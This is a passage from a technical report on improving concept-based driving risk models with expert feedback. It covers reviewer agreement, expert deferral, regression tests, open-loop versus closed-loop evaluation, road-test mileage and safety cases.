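where r is the reliability of one person. With r = 0.571, three people are enough for 0.80. If the kappa of 0.325 for visibility is used as a rough value for r, the same result takes eight or nine people. It would be cheaper to improve the question, for instance by asking whether a driver at the stop line can see at least 40 metres of the crossing road.

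When two reviewers still disagree, a third can decide. In *Annotation of Car Trajectories based on Driving Patterns* (2017), two experts marked each recorded drive and another annotator combined their work. Agreement rose after this step, which was partly to be expected because the combined version started from the experts' own marks. The increase therefore doesn't show that the result was more accurate.

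Reviewing everything twice is rarely necessary. For *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023), five annotators all labelled the same 5,400 people and 3,000 vehicles, while each remaining person or vehicle had a single annotator. The researchers used the shared set to find annotators' systematic biases and correct them early. A driving team could mix shared clips into every reviewer's queue, which would also reveal whether a reviewer becomes careless towards the end of a shift.

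A second opinion can also come from a fixed rule. The method of Betschinske and Peters replays a recording as if the driver had never braked. In an invented example, a car travels at 10 metres per second towards a stationary van 15 metres ahead. The system brakes because a collision is 1.5 seconds away, and in the recording the driver also brakes and stops in time. The rule moves the car along its recorded path at its original speed and keeps the van's movement as recorded. The two overlap after 1.5 seconds, so the braking counts as justified. If the van had turned off the road after one second, the braking would count as false.

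In the cones example, the replay would show nothing in the lane, so the method would reject the alert, however tense the street looked. But Betschinske and Peters tested the method on drone recordings that gave the system the true positions of all road users in its field of view, so the test included no ghost objects. They also designed the rule to err only by classifying some justified braking as false. That is prudent when deciding whether a braking system is good enough to sell, but it would be dangerous when choosing training data, because each such mistake would teach a risk model to ignore a real hazard.

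### When an override should count

Accepting every expert override can make concept values less accurate. If the model is right about a concept 90% of the time, the expert is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, then in 100 clips the expert corrects about 8 of the model's 10 errors but also changes about 18 of its 90 correct values. Accuracy drops from 90% to 80%, and only about 8 of the 26 overrides are right.

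Requiring two experts to agree before changing a value reverses the result. If both are right 80% of the time and err independently, together they correct 6.4 of the model's 10 mistakes and spoil 3.6 of its 90 correct values, which raises accuracy from 90% to 92.8%. The benefit depends on their errors being independent, so a second opinion doesn't help if both experts misread the same silhouette because the sun was behind the cones.

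The team can also ask the expert only about scenes where the expert is likely to do better than the model. Suppose the model judges 97% of 80 clear scenes and 62% of 20 difficult ones correctly, which again makes 90% overall. If the expert decides the difficult scenes and is still right 80% of the time, overall accuracy rises to 93.6%, and the team asks only a fifth as many questions.

A model can learn which cases these are. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, add one more possible answer to every concept, which means "ask the expert". Training counts the cost of each decision as follows:

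- If the model answers, the cost is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.
- If it asks, the cost is λ for the question, plus 1 if the expert is wrong.

The best policy is to ask the expert whenever the model's chance of error exceeds the expert's by more than λ. With λ = 0.05, each question is penalised one twentieth as much as an error. The table applies this rule to the invented risk model, with invented error rates for one scene.

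| Concept | Model's chance of error | Expert's chance of error, plus λ | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian near lane | 30% | 20% + 5% = 25% | Expert |
| Stopped vehicle ahead | 10% | 3% + 5% = 8% | Expert |
| Wet road | 12% | 15% + 5% = 20% | Model |
| Parked cars along the street | 4% | 1% + 5% = 6% | Model |

The expert is more reliable than the model on parked cars, but not by enough to justify a question. The model learns these percentages indirectly from examples that contain the correct value and the expert's answer, so nobody has to enter them. It could learn to query the expert about "stopped vehicle" near cones, even where the activation is high, if the examples include enough phantoms that an expert recognised.

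In the experiments by Pugnana and colleagues, the penalty for asking the expert, λ, strongly affected both deferral and accuracy. On artificial data with an expert who was always right, the model passed every final decision to the expert when λ was very small, but made 30% of them itself at λ = 0.05 and 83% at λ = 0.15. On everyday pictures with a concept list that could not distinguish a deer from a cat, accuracy was 98.4% with no penalty, even though the model still made 82% of the final decisions itself. Accuracy fell to 82.9% at λ = 0.5. The expert supplied information that the concepts lacked, so deferral may help when a hazard is missing from the list.

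The bird pictures were a harder test because the simulated expert made mistakes about concepts, in line with the doubts the original annotators had reported. Learned deferral can avoid questions the expert would probably get wrong, but it can't make an unreliable expert useful, so asking about concepts brought no advantage over asking only about the species.

The method would need changes for driving. It treats all errors alike, but missing a pedestrian is much worse than overlooking a wet road. It handles each concept separately and, unlike the rules for choosing a concept to check, doesn't account for how much the answer would change the risk. It also assumes a single expert. Safety drivers and annotators make different mistakes, so the team would have to train a separate policy for each person, or at least for each group.

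Simpler ways of sharing authority have the same problem. *Are They the Same Picture?* (Balloli, Beery and Bondi-Kelly, 2024) describes a system for recognising individual elephants that takes a weighted average of a neural network's ranking and an expert's. Someone has to tune the weight to each user's expertise. For a risk model, a team could use fixed rules until it has data on its reviewers. For example, one reviewer could raise a predicted risk, but lowering it would take two.

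### Testing scenes the edit should not touch

In the cone case, two reviewers agree that the lane was empty, and a search finds 200 similar clips. The engineers correct the labels on these clips and keep half of them for testing. They add the other half to the training data, along with some clips of real stopped vehicles, and retrain the concept encoder. The retrained model no longer falsely detects a vehicle in the original clip, but this is weak evidence that the error is fixed, since that clip was in the training data.

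A regression test checks whether a change has damaged something that used to work. The invented results below compare the old model with two attempts at the repair.

| Test scenes | What the team counts | Old model | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 clips with cones and an empty lane, not used in training | False alerts | 75 | 8 | 14 |
| 400 clips with a real stopped vehicle, some beside cones | Missed vehicles | 12 | 31 | 11 |
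| 300 scenes from earlier corrections | Old faults that have returned | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 5,000 random clips from other drives | Alerts that differ from the old model's | – | 46 | 9 |

On the first two rows, the first attempt cuts total errors from the old model's 87 to 39, but it misses more than twice as many real vehicles. The team should therefore set a limit for each row before looking at any results, and no improvement in one row should compensate for a failure in another. The engineers reject the first attempt, add more examples of real stopped vehicles and train again. The second attempt removes slightly fewer false alarms than the first but misses no more vehicles than the old model.

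The random clips matter because nobody expected the edit to affect them. Averages are of little use, since ten new alerts and ten lost ones cancel out. The team should compare the two models clip by clip and have reviewers look at every difference, without telling them which model raised the alert. It should also compare the activations. If the "parked cars" activation has risen in hundreds of streets without triggering an alert, the next edit may trigger one.

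This comparison can also uncover faults that no reviewer could see in the activations. If the "parked cars" activation had carried a small signal about the ball and the retrained encoder lost it, a reviewer would notice nothing wrong with the concept, but the missing alert would appear among the changed decisions.

The number of scenes limits what a test with no misses can show. If a new model misses none of 400 real vehicles, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 0.75%. To show that it misses fewer than one in a thousand, a team needs around 3,000 such scenes without a miss. For rare hazards, such as a wheelchair user at night, it may be that no fleet has enough recordings, and staged or simulated scenes would have to fill part of the gap.

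Someone other than the engineer who made the edit should choose the test scenes. The scenes should come from different drives than the training data, because otherwise the model may recognise the street. Test sets also become less reliable with reuse. After ten rejected attempts, the eleventh may pass because the engineers have gradually adapted the model to those clips. Replacing the random clips before each release prevents this, but the scenes from earlier corrections should stay, to check whether old faults have returned.

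If the edited model plans the car's path, the team would have to run the planner in a simulation where other road users respond, as well as test it on recordings, because recorded traffic cannot react when the car does something new.

### Release and record

Someone other than the person who proposed the edit should approve the release, and should see the failed attempts as well as the successful one. The previous version has to remain available so the team can return to it within minutes if something goes wrong.

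Many edits only make sense to someone who knows the case behind them, so the team needs a record of each one. The record for the cone case could look like this.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Case | Clip and model version; selected because nobody braked after the alert |
| Model's output | Pedestrian 0.1, stopped vehicle 0.9, wet road 0.2, parked cars 0.6; risk 0.54 |
| First reviewer | No stopped vehicle, certain; pedestrian 20%; answered before seeing the activations |
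| Second reviewer | No stopped vehicle, certain; pedestrian "can't tell" |
| Diagnosis | Encoder mistakes cones for vehicles; 200 similar clips found |
| Change | Labels corrected in 200 clips, 100 of them used in training; real stopped vehicles added; encoder retrained; risk weights unchanged |
| Reason for this change | A lower weight would also have hidden real stopped vehicles |
| Tests | First attempt rejected for 31 missed vehicles; second attempt passed |
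| Responsibility | Names of both reviewers, the engineer and the person who approved the release |
| Review date | After the next change to the concept list or the cameras |

The team should keep the reviewers' original answers on record even if it later overrules them. Where a reliable answer becomes available, for example from lidar measurements or from the rest of the clip, the team can work out how often each reviewer was right about each concept. A learned deferral policy needs these data for training. The data may also show that a reviewer who is excellent at spotting stopped vehicles is no better than the model at judging whether a road is wet, and should no longer receive questions about wet roads.

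## Whether refinement improves driving after deployment

In the cone example, the second attempt at a repair passed every test and went into service. The team now wants to know whether its cars are safer and whether the reviewers' time was worthwhile. The test is whether a model refined through expert feedback on concepts drives more safely, or warns better, in service than the same model improved by ordinary means with the same effort. A refined model could easily outperform the old one but do no better than one retrained on more data.

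### How close the evidence comes to the road

The table orders the driving results by how close each kind of test comes to ordinary traffic.

| Level | What the test measures | Results for concept methods in driving |
|---|---|---|
| Concept and label accuracy | Whether activations match the labels | Tests on BDD-OIA and SDD-OIA; CW-Net's concept reports |
| Open-loop scores | Planned paths or alerts on recordings | Feature suppression on NAVSIM by Motzkus and Bernhard |
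| Closed-loop simulation | What happens when the car follows its own plans | CW-Net in nuPlan; driver feedback in RESPOND |
| Closed track | A real car in staged situations | CW-Net's stops beside the cone and the cyclist |
| Public roads | A real car in ordinary traffic | CW-Net around Las Vegas, without safety figures |

Only the suppression test and RESPOND compared driving before and after a change. Neither tested an expert's correction of a risk judgement or included a model improved by ordinary retraining.

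*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, treats the first version of NAVSIM as an open-loop test with simulated scores. The second version is closer to closed-loop because it adds synthetic images of what the car would see after its first move. Motzkus and Bernhard call NAVSIM an open-loop benchmark, which fits their evidence better than their later description of their edit as a way to improve "closed-loop behavior".

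Recorded drives are a fairer test of a model that only warns the driver than of a planner, because an alert doesn't steer the car. But they can't show whether the driver would have reacted to an alert in time, or would have started ignoring alerts after repeated false alarms.

### From recorded traffic to traffic that reacts

Older open-loop tests measured how far a planned path strayed from the one a human drove. According to *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which introduced the method behind NAVSIM's second version, this distance has almost no correlation with closed-loop scores in nuPlan, while the extended NAVSIM score correlates strongly with them.

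*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares NAVSIM with Bench2Drive, where the car must complete 220 short routes in a simulator with traffic that responds to it. Across eight planners with complete published results, the first-version NAVSIM score gave nearly the same order as Bench2Drive, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be the same order).

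The individual components had weaker correlations: 0.83 for progress, 0.71 for staying in the drivable area, 0.59 for time-to-collision and only 0.45 for at-fault collisions. The collision correlation is probably low because the planners differed so little, with all eight scoring between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100 on collisions. With so few planners, its true value could also be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.9.

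The planner SafeDrive had the best scores for collisions, drivable area and time-to-collision but came only fifth on Bench2Drive, and the reason is unclear. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its caution, because Bench2Drive can multiply a route's score by 0.7 each time the car drives too slowly. But in their data, two planners that made less progress than SafeDrive on NAVSIM beat it on Bench2Drive, and the scoring protocol they used for this comparison reports slow driving separately.

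Caution can still hurt performance over a longer drive. Wang and colleagues describe a car that drives slightly too slowly and loses about 2% of its progress score in a four-second NAVSIM scene. On a full route, it might miss a green light, wait through the red phase and run out of time. The feature suppression that Motzkus and Bernhard tested also reduced progress, so its effect over a whole route could differ considerably from its effect on NAVSIM.

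Some improvements show up mainly in closed-loop tests. *DriveMind* (2026) describes a planner that keeps several hypotheses about the traffic from one moment to the next. This design gave a small gain on NAVSIM and a much larger one on the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive, where committing too early to a wrong hypothesis has consequences. A concept edit that helps a car recover from its mistakes might similarly look almost useless in an open-loop test.

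### A better score with more collisions

A correlation across eight planners compares whole systems from different teams, but an engineer who edits one planner needs to know whether a higher score for that planner means better driving. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond the Benchmark* for ordinary retraining, without concepts. They adapted a published planner to a new car and city and ran it in 90 four-second events, where a generative model produced the camera images as the car moved.

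Retraining began with imitation of human drivers. From there, they tried several rewards, each of which produced a different planner.

| Planner | Open-loop score | Successful events | Events with an at-fault collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.698 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| After imitation | 0.784 | 84.4% | 7.8% |
| Imitation, then reward for the planned path | 0.809 | 78.1% | 12.2% |
| Imitation, then reward for the driven path | 0.763 | 94.4% | 2.6% |
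| The same, with a limit based on human speed changes | 0.785 | 95.2% | 1.9% |

The planner with the best open-loop score had the most collisions. Rewarding the driven path lowered the open-loop score but made the simulated driving much safer.

The reason is that the planner plans a path several seconds long, but the car follows only the first 0.53 seconds before the planner computes a new one. After training on the planned-path reward, the first part of each plan was 0.70 metres per second faster than the car was going. This had little effect on the reward. When Zhu and colleagues made the first part of recorded human paths 1 metre per second faster, the score changed by less than 0.001 on average. But in the closed loop, the car speeds up a little with every new plan. Seven plans in four seconds could add almost 5 metres per second if nothing else slowed the car.

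A concept edit could cause the same problem. If suppressing a feature makes the planner choose paths that start slightly too fast, an open-loop score might not reveal it.

The evidence for this reversal is limited. In 90 events, the increase in collisions from 7.8% to 12.2% is about four events, and half of the events came from scenes where the published planner had failed an open-loop test. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the training on NAVSIM data, the planned-path reward raised the open-loop score from 0.862 to 0.880 and reduced collisions from 4.4% to 3.1%. A higher open-loop score can therefore reflect a real improvement, but a team has to run a closed-loop test to know whether it does.

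### When the recording gives away the answer

In a recording, the car's own motion can reveal what the human driver was about to do. Zhu and colleagues found that their planner used the car's acceleration to detect when the driver had begun to brake, and then slowed down without using the scene. To counter this, they set the acceleration to zero in half of the training samples and added noise to it in the rest.

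Speed can have the same effect. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), which accompanies an openly published driving model, explains that a planner can predict most recorded driving by assuming the car will keep its current speed. Such a planner brakes too late when the car ahead slows down, so the recipe withholds the speed until the network has learned to interpret the camera images.

Results on recordings could also mislead a team that has retrained a concept. Suppose the encoder learns to raise the activation for "stopped vehicle ahead" whenever the human driver starts braking. The concept becomes more accurate on recordings, and the open-loop score may rise too. After deployment, no human brakes first, so the activation stays low until it is too late to brake safely.

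In *ExceptionDrive*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) avoid giving the planner this hint. They edited hazards such as collapsed road surfaces into 3,181 real scenes and left the planner's other inputs unchanged, so the recorded speed comes from a drive without the hazard. The seven planners they tested changed their paths by 1.3 to 2.2 metres on average, but still planned a path into the hazard region in 78% to 92% of the scenes.

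These rates are weak evidence of how often the planners would crash. A real car might have noticed the hazard earlier and already slowed down, and Luo and colleagues state that they don't measure closed-loop safety. But the paired scenes could be used to compare an old planner with a refined one. A team that added a concept for damaged road surfaces could check whether the refined planner avoids them more often and still drives normally in the unedited scenes.

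### From the simulator to the street

Closed-loop results can also differ between a simulator and the real world. *Cam2Sim* (2026) describes a driving system that ran three times in each of three settings: the real world, an ordinary simulator, and a simulator with images reconstructed from real recordings. The system never completed the scenario in the ordinary simulator. It completed all three runs in the simulator with reconstructed images, where its paths were also closer to those from the real world.

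Cam2Sim's preliminary results suggest that poor graphics alone can make a driving system fail. A false "stopped vehicle" activation in a simulator may therefore come from the rendering, and experts could spend days correcting a fault that doesn't occur on real roads. They could also miss a real fault if the simulator leaves out the detail that triggers it.

### How many miles a road test needs

The most direct test would put the old model in some cars and the refined one in others, and then count serious events. If the events are independent and both groups drive on similar roads, the distance each group needs is approximately:

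miles per group = (z₁ + z₂)² × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₁ − r₂)²

Here r₁ and r₂ are the event rates of the two models. Setting z₁ = 1.96 limits the chance of a false finding to 5% when there is no real difference, and z₂ = 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

Suppose the old model has one serious event per million miles and the refined model reduces this by 20%. The formula gives 2.8² × 1.8 / 0.2², or about 350 million miles for each group. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year, split evenly between the models, would need 14 years, and the team would have replaced both models many times by then.

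The table shows how the distance depends on what the team counts. All the rates are invented.

| What the team counts | Events per million miles, old model | Refined model | Miles per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All serious events | 1 | 0.8 | 350 million |
| All serious events, after a repair that halves a type making up 5% of them | 1 | 0.975 | 25 billion |
| Only events of that type | 0.05 | 0.025 | 940 million |
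| Near misses | 100 | 80 | 3.5 million |

The second and third rows are the most relevant to concept feedback, because an expert usually corrects one kind of fault at a time. Even if refinement eliminated every event caused by phantom vehicles, the change in the overall event rate would be too small to detect. Counting only the affected type of event makes the improvement much easier to detect, but someone has to define that type before the test and classify each event without knowing which model was driving.

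Two versions of a warning model are easier to compare. Both can process the same video, with only one connected to the alarm, so weather, traffic and route are identical. Reviewers then need to check only the moments when the versions disagree. This shows which version gives better alerts, but not how many crashes the silent version would have prevented.

### Near misses, hard braking and replayed scenes

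A test that counts near misses needs only a hundredth of the mileage in the table because near misses are a hundred times as frequent, but they must be defined in a way that a computer can apply. In *A knowledge-augmented dataset of high-risk driving scenarios with LLM annotations*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) count braking as hard when a car slows by more than 3 metres per second squared. Their most extreme category contains events in which the time-to-collision is below two seconds or the predicted paths of two road users overlap within two seconds. They extracted 31,398 high-risk events from 20 collections of recorded traffic, and 1,036 of these were extreme.

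The number of hard-braking events is a poor measure of a planner's safety when the planner controls the brakes. A repair that stops a car from braking for phantom vehicles will reduce that number even if it prevents no collisions. A planner that overlooks cyclists also brakes less, so its count could be low even though it is more likely to hit them.

Near misses track danger more closely, but their total can fall without making every road user safer. If a refined model keeps a larger gap in slow queues, near misses may fall by 20% while the risk to cyclists stays the same. Teams should therefore count near misses separately for each kind of road user and situation, although this requires some of the mileage they hoped to save.

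The choice of threshold also matters when comparing models. Huang and colleagues first filter for the 10% of moments with the highest risk in each source. This works for finding interesting events, but a team that applied the filter separately to each model would flag 10% of moments for both, even if one was much safer.

Replaying road events in a simulator can yield more information from the miles a fleet has already driven. *Sim2Val* (2025) pairs events from road tests with simulated versions, each of which replays two seconds of the recording and then simulates eight more. If the simulated and real results vary together, many more simulated scenes can make the estimate of real-world results more precise.

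With enough simulated scenes, the remaining variance is about 1 − ρ² of the original, where ρ is the correlation between simulated and real results. In one Sim2Val test on nuPlan junction scenes, ρ² was 0.568. If crashes followed the same pattern, the 350 million miles would shrink to about 150 million. They probably wouldn't, because almost every event has zero crashes, whereas the road tests measured things that have a value for every event, such as how well the car kept to the middle of its lane.

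Replays also contain only the situations that cars have already met, so they say least about the hazards missing from a concept list.

### The same expert hours spent on ordinary retraining

Even a perfect road test of the old model against the refined one would leave out the second half of the claim. The experts could have spent their time on something else. A fair comparison would start from one model and give several teams the same number of expert hours:

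- One team corrects concept values and labels, and engineers edit the model accordingly.
- Another only relabels clips as dangerous or harmless, or marks the path the car should have taken.
- A third collects and labels new scenes.
- A control group continues training on the old data without any expert feedback.

Suppose two teams have 100 hours each. One reviews the concepts in each clip, which takes two minutes, and the other gives each clip a yes-or-no label, which takes 30 seconds. The first team gets through 3,000 clips and the second 12,000, so each concept review has to improve the model as much as four plain labels to match them. That is plausible if the review shows that cones are causing the false alarms, but less plausible if it only confirms that a street was empty. The comparison should also count the hours engineers spend fitting and testing a concept layer, which plain relabelling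 doesn't require.

Ordinary retraining can be a strong alternative to concept feedback. On NAVSIM data, Zhu and colleagues raised their planner's closed-loop success rate from 53.9% to 88.3% using only imitation of human driving. Outside driving, Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that retraining on suitable images worked better than concept pruning.

Motzkus and Bernhard claim, more modestly, that their method avoids expensive rounds of data collection and retraining in which engineers largely guess at the cause of a fault. This could be true even if the edited planner drove no better than a retrained one, provided editing took less time. They compared the edited planner only with unedited ones, so their results don't show how much editing saves over retraining or how the resulting planners differ in driving.

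The options may also work best together. Once an expert finds that cones falsely trigger the "stopped vehicle" concept, the team knows which scenes to collect. Another group could use concepts only to decide what to record, then retrain in the usual way. If that group did as well as the first, the benefit of concepts would come from the diagnosis, and the team could do without concept-based edits.

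Such an experiment no longer requires a car company's resources, at least in simulation. KE:SAI trains its model on public data in less than a day on one machine with eight GPUs, and a single command tests it on six benchmarks. Training each of the five groups three times would take about two weeks on that machine. The repeats are needed because random variation can hide a real improvement or create a false one. On Bench2Drive, for example, the same model's score varies by about five points between runs.

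### What developers say they do with a diagnosis

Motional's account of the cone case is the closest to a report that concept feedback improved a car's driving. Tomov credits the explanation with helping to "ultimately resolve the car's quirk", but he doesn't say how often the car stopped beside the cone before and after the repair. His article also promotes a technology he helped develop, and he thinks regulators could come to require tools like it.

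The team collected data on a private track and on public roads around Las Vegas, with an experienced safety operator in the driver's seat. Tomov reports no crash, near-miss or intervention rates from the public roads and doesn't compare groups of cars. The Las Vegas drives therefore show that CW-Net can run in a real car in traffic, which simulations can't establish, but they don't show that the car became safer.

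Julie Shah, one of the senior researchers, is more cautious about repairs. MIT News quotes her as saying that the method "could be used in engineering and development to improve the technology".

A small track test could have supported Tomov's account. If the car stopped on all of 20 passes before the repair and on none of 20 afterwards, the fault would clearly be much rarer in that place. The true rate of false stops there could still be as high as 14%, and the same fault might occur in other places. But the test would take an afternoon rather than 14 years, and a second car with an ordinarily retrained planner could drive the same passes for comparison.

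### Concept models in a safety case

Developers have to argue that a car is safe before it has driven hundreds of millions of miles. They do this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation* (Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues, 2024) describes how a concept bottleneck model could support a safety case. Its example is a component that recognises roadworks signs so that the car can hand control back to its driver.

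The safety argument uses goal structuring notation, which draws the argument as a tree. The top goal is that the component meets its safety requirements, and the lower goals are narrower ones that evidence can support. The concept model contributes to four of the lower goals.

| Goal | Contribution of the concept model |
|---|---|
| The specification is adequate | Describes each sign by its colours, shape, numbers and symbol |
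| The design can meet the requirements | Has a readable layer to which engineers can add rules |
| Tests show that it meets them | Allows a separate test for each concept |
| The system detects problems in operation | Allows an alarm when the concepts contradict one another |

A requirement such as "Roadwork signs shall be detected" normally leads to a minimum recall for these signs. With the concept model, it also leads to minimum recalls for the white background, red border, triangular shape and construction symbol. In operation, a rule can raise an alarm if the model detects two shapes for one sign.

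Making the model readable reduced its accuracy. Over 50 training runs, the concept model classified 97.3% of signs correctly on average, compared with 99.1% for an ordinary network. Costa de Araujo and colleagues attribute the loss partly to rounding the concepts to 0 or 1, which they did to prevent leakage.

The paper's best concept model mistook one roadworks sign for a yield sign because it recognised the colours and shape but not the construction symbol. The concepts it reported were consistent with each other, so none of the proposed safety rules would have raised an alarm. The paper also suggests measuring an error's severity by counting the wrong concepts. The missed roadworks sign then scores only 1 and a badly blurred ice warning scores 7, even though missing the roadworks sign is the failure the component is meant to prevent.

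Traffic signs are also an easy case because their designers gave them a fixed set of colours and shapes. Costa de Araujo and colleagues expect pedestrians to be much harder to describe this way.

A risk model would need further requirements, because its concepts can be accurate without affecting how the car drives. For "close to cyclist", one requirement could set a minimum recall of 95%, which the 77% average in the CW-Net preprint would not meet. Another could require the planned path to keep a safe distance from the cyclist when all backup systems are ignored. A third could require the planner to leave less room when engineers set the concept to zero, which would be evidence that the planner uses the concept. The team would have to repeat these tests after every edit, because the earlier results would be for the model before the edit.
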